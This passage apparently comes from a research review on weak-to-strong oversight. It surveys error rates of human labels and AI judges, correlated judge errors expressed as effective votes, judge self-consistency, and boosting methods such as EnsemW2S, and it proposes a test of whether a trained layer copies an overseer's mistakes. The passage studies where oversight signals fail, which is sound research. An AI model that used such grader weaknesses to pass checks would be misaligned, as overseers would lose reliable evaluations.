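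Corrections that assume random errors did not help much with wrong answer keys. When half of the reference answers were wrong, the best method Zhu and Kang tested still scored more than three points below training on a correct key. Gupta and Joshi report that a correction resembling the noise-corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues failed on such data even when given the true error rates.

### How often graders are wrong

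Human labels can have a much higher error rate than the 10% noise used in many boosting experiments. Zhu and Kang checked 600 human-written examples from a widely used data set that pairs questions with database queries, and found that 372 (62%) were wrong. Training on the corrected versions raised accuracy by 5% to 12%. This data set was already known for its errors, so the 62% figure is not typical.

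Error rates for AI graders depend heavily on the task and the model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of paired responses. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, the best judge was wrong 3.6% of the time and the worst 35.5%. Graders also often make one kind of error more than the other. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model grading math answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A simple rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

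The rates also vary with difficulty, as they would for an overseer. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that had no answer key and rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of the questions and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from the weakest model it graded, but only 17% of those from the strongest.

### Whether the errors are independent

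If errors were independent, a panel of graders could remove most of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the questions. Independent judges with those error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by voting, but the panel reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

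The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For k = 9 judges this gives 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 2.6. People had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by the same measure, depending on the data set. But the human majority also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

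Errors also cluster within a question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between the errors automatic checkers make when grading several attempts at the same question. At that correlation, eight graded attempts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The errors may be correlated partly because some questions are harder to grade, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

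Asking the same judge again helps only with errors that vary from one query to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority. About three in ten questions always got the same verdict, while on 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote of 11 was enough to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time, though a stable verdict is not necessarily correct.

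The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the models ran at a temperature of 1, which adds randomness to their answers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also finds unstable judges. Its steadiest model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the cases on one benchmark. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0, and some were highly consistent. One of these, Qwen 3 8B, was wrong on 35.5% of the questions with objective answers. If it repeats itself as reliably on those questions, most of its errors are persistent. It also strongly favored responses based on their order, a systematic error that swapping the order can expose.

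None of these studies asked a person the same question twice, so they can't tell us how much of human error is persistent.

### Boosting with language models

Language models can also serve as base classifiers. In *Language models are weak learners* (2023), Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter converted rows of a table into text, asked a language model to summarize a carefully chosen set of them, and used the summary as instructions for classifying new rows. Each summary is a base classifier, and boosting combines them. The combination easily beat both a single summary and asking the model directly, with or without a few examples. These comparisons do not test the effect of label noise.

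*EnsemW2S* extends AdaBoost to models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It puts a weight on every token of the training answers, and raises the weight when the latest model gets the token wrong. A model choosing among thousands of tokens may be wrong more than half of the time, so the usual requirement of a weighted error below one half would be too strict. The method instead requires each new model to beat the error rate e₀ of the original, untuned model. Its vote weight is

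α = ln((1 − e)/e) + ln(e₀/(1 − e₀)).

If e₀ is 0.6 and the new model's weighted error e is 0.55, the vote weight is about 0.2, whereas AdaBoost would give this model a negative vote. Combining models this way improved accuracy by up to 4% on familiar kinds of questions and 6% on harder questions from a different data set. A stronger model trained on the combined answers gained up to 3.2%.

Since the boosting uses correct labels, the reported gains don't show how the method would handle wrong ones. The method's weights grow exponentially, as AdaBoost's do. In the example above, the weight of a wrong token in the training answers would grow by a factor of about 1.23 each time a new model disagreed with it, so ten such disagreements would multiply it by nearly eight. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) also combines weak supervisors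 with AdaBoost and gradient boosting, on the theory that each new supervisor should make up for the weaknesses of the previous one.

None of these experiments used an overseer's judgments as labels to test for the failure that Long and Servedio proved. Burns and colleagues came closest when they trained a final layer on frozen features, a setup that the theorem covers. The layer learned well from randomly flipped labels, so the failure did not ruin accuracy there. But the theorem concerns data with small margins, and Burns and colleagues did not vary the margin or compare the result with a noise-tolerant method.

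A direct test would train the same final layer on correct labels, on the overseer's labels, and on correct labels randomly flipped at the overseer's error rate. If the random flips greatly reduced accuracy and a noise-corrected loss restored it, the cause would be the one the theorem describes. If accuracy fell only with the overseer's labels, the layer would be copying the overseer's mistakes.
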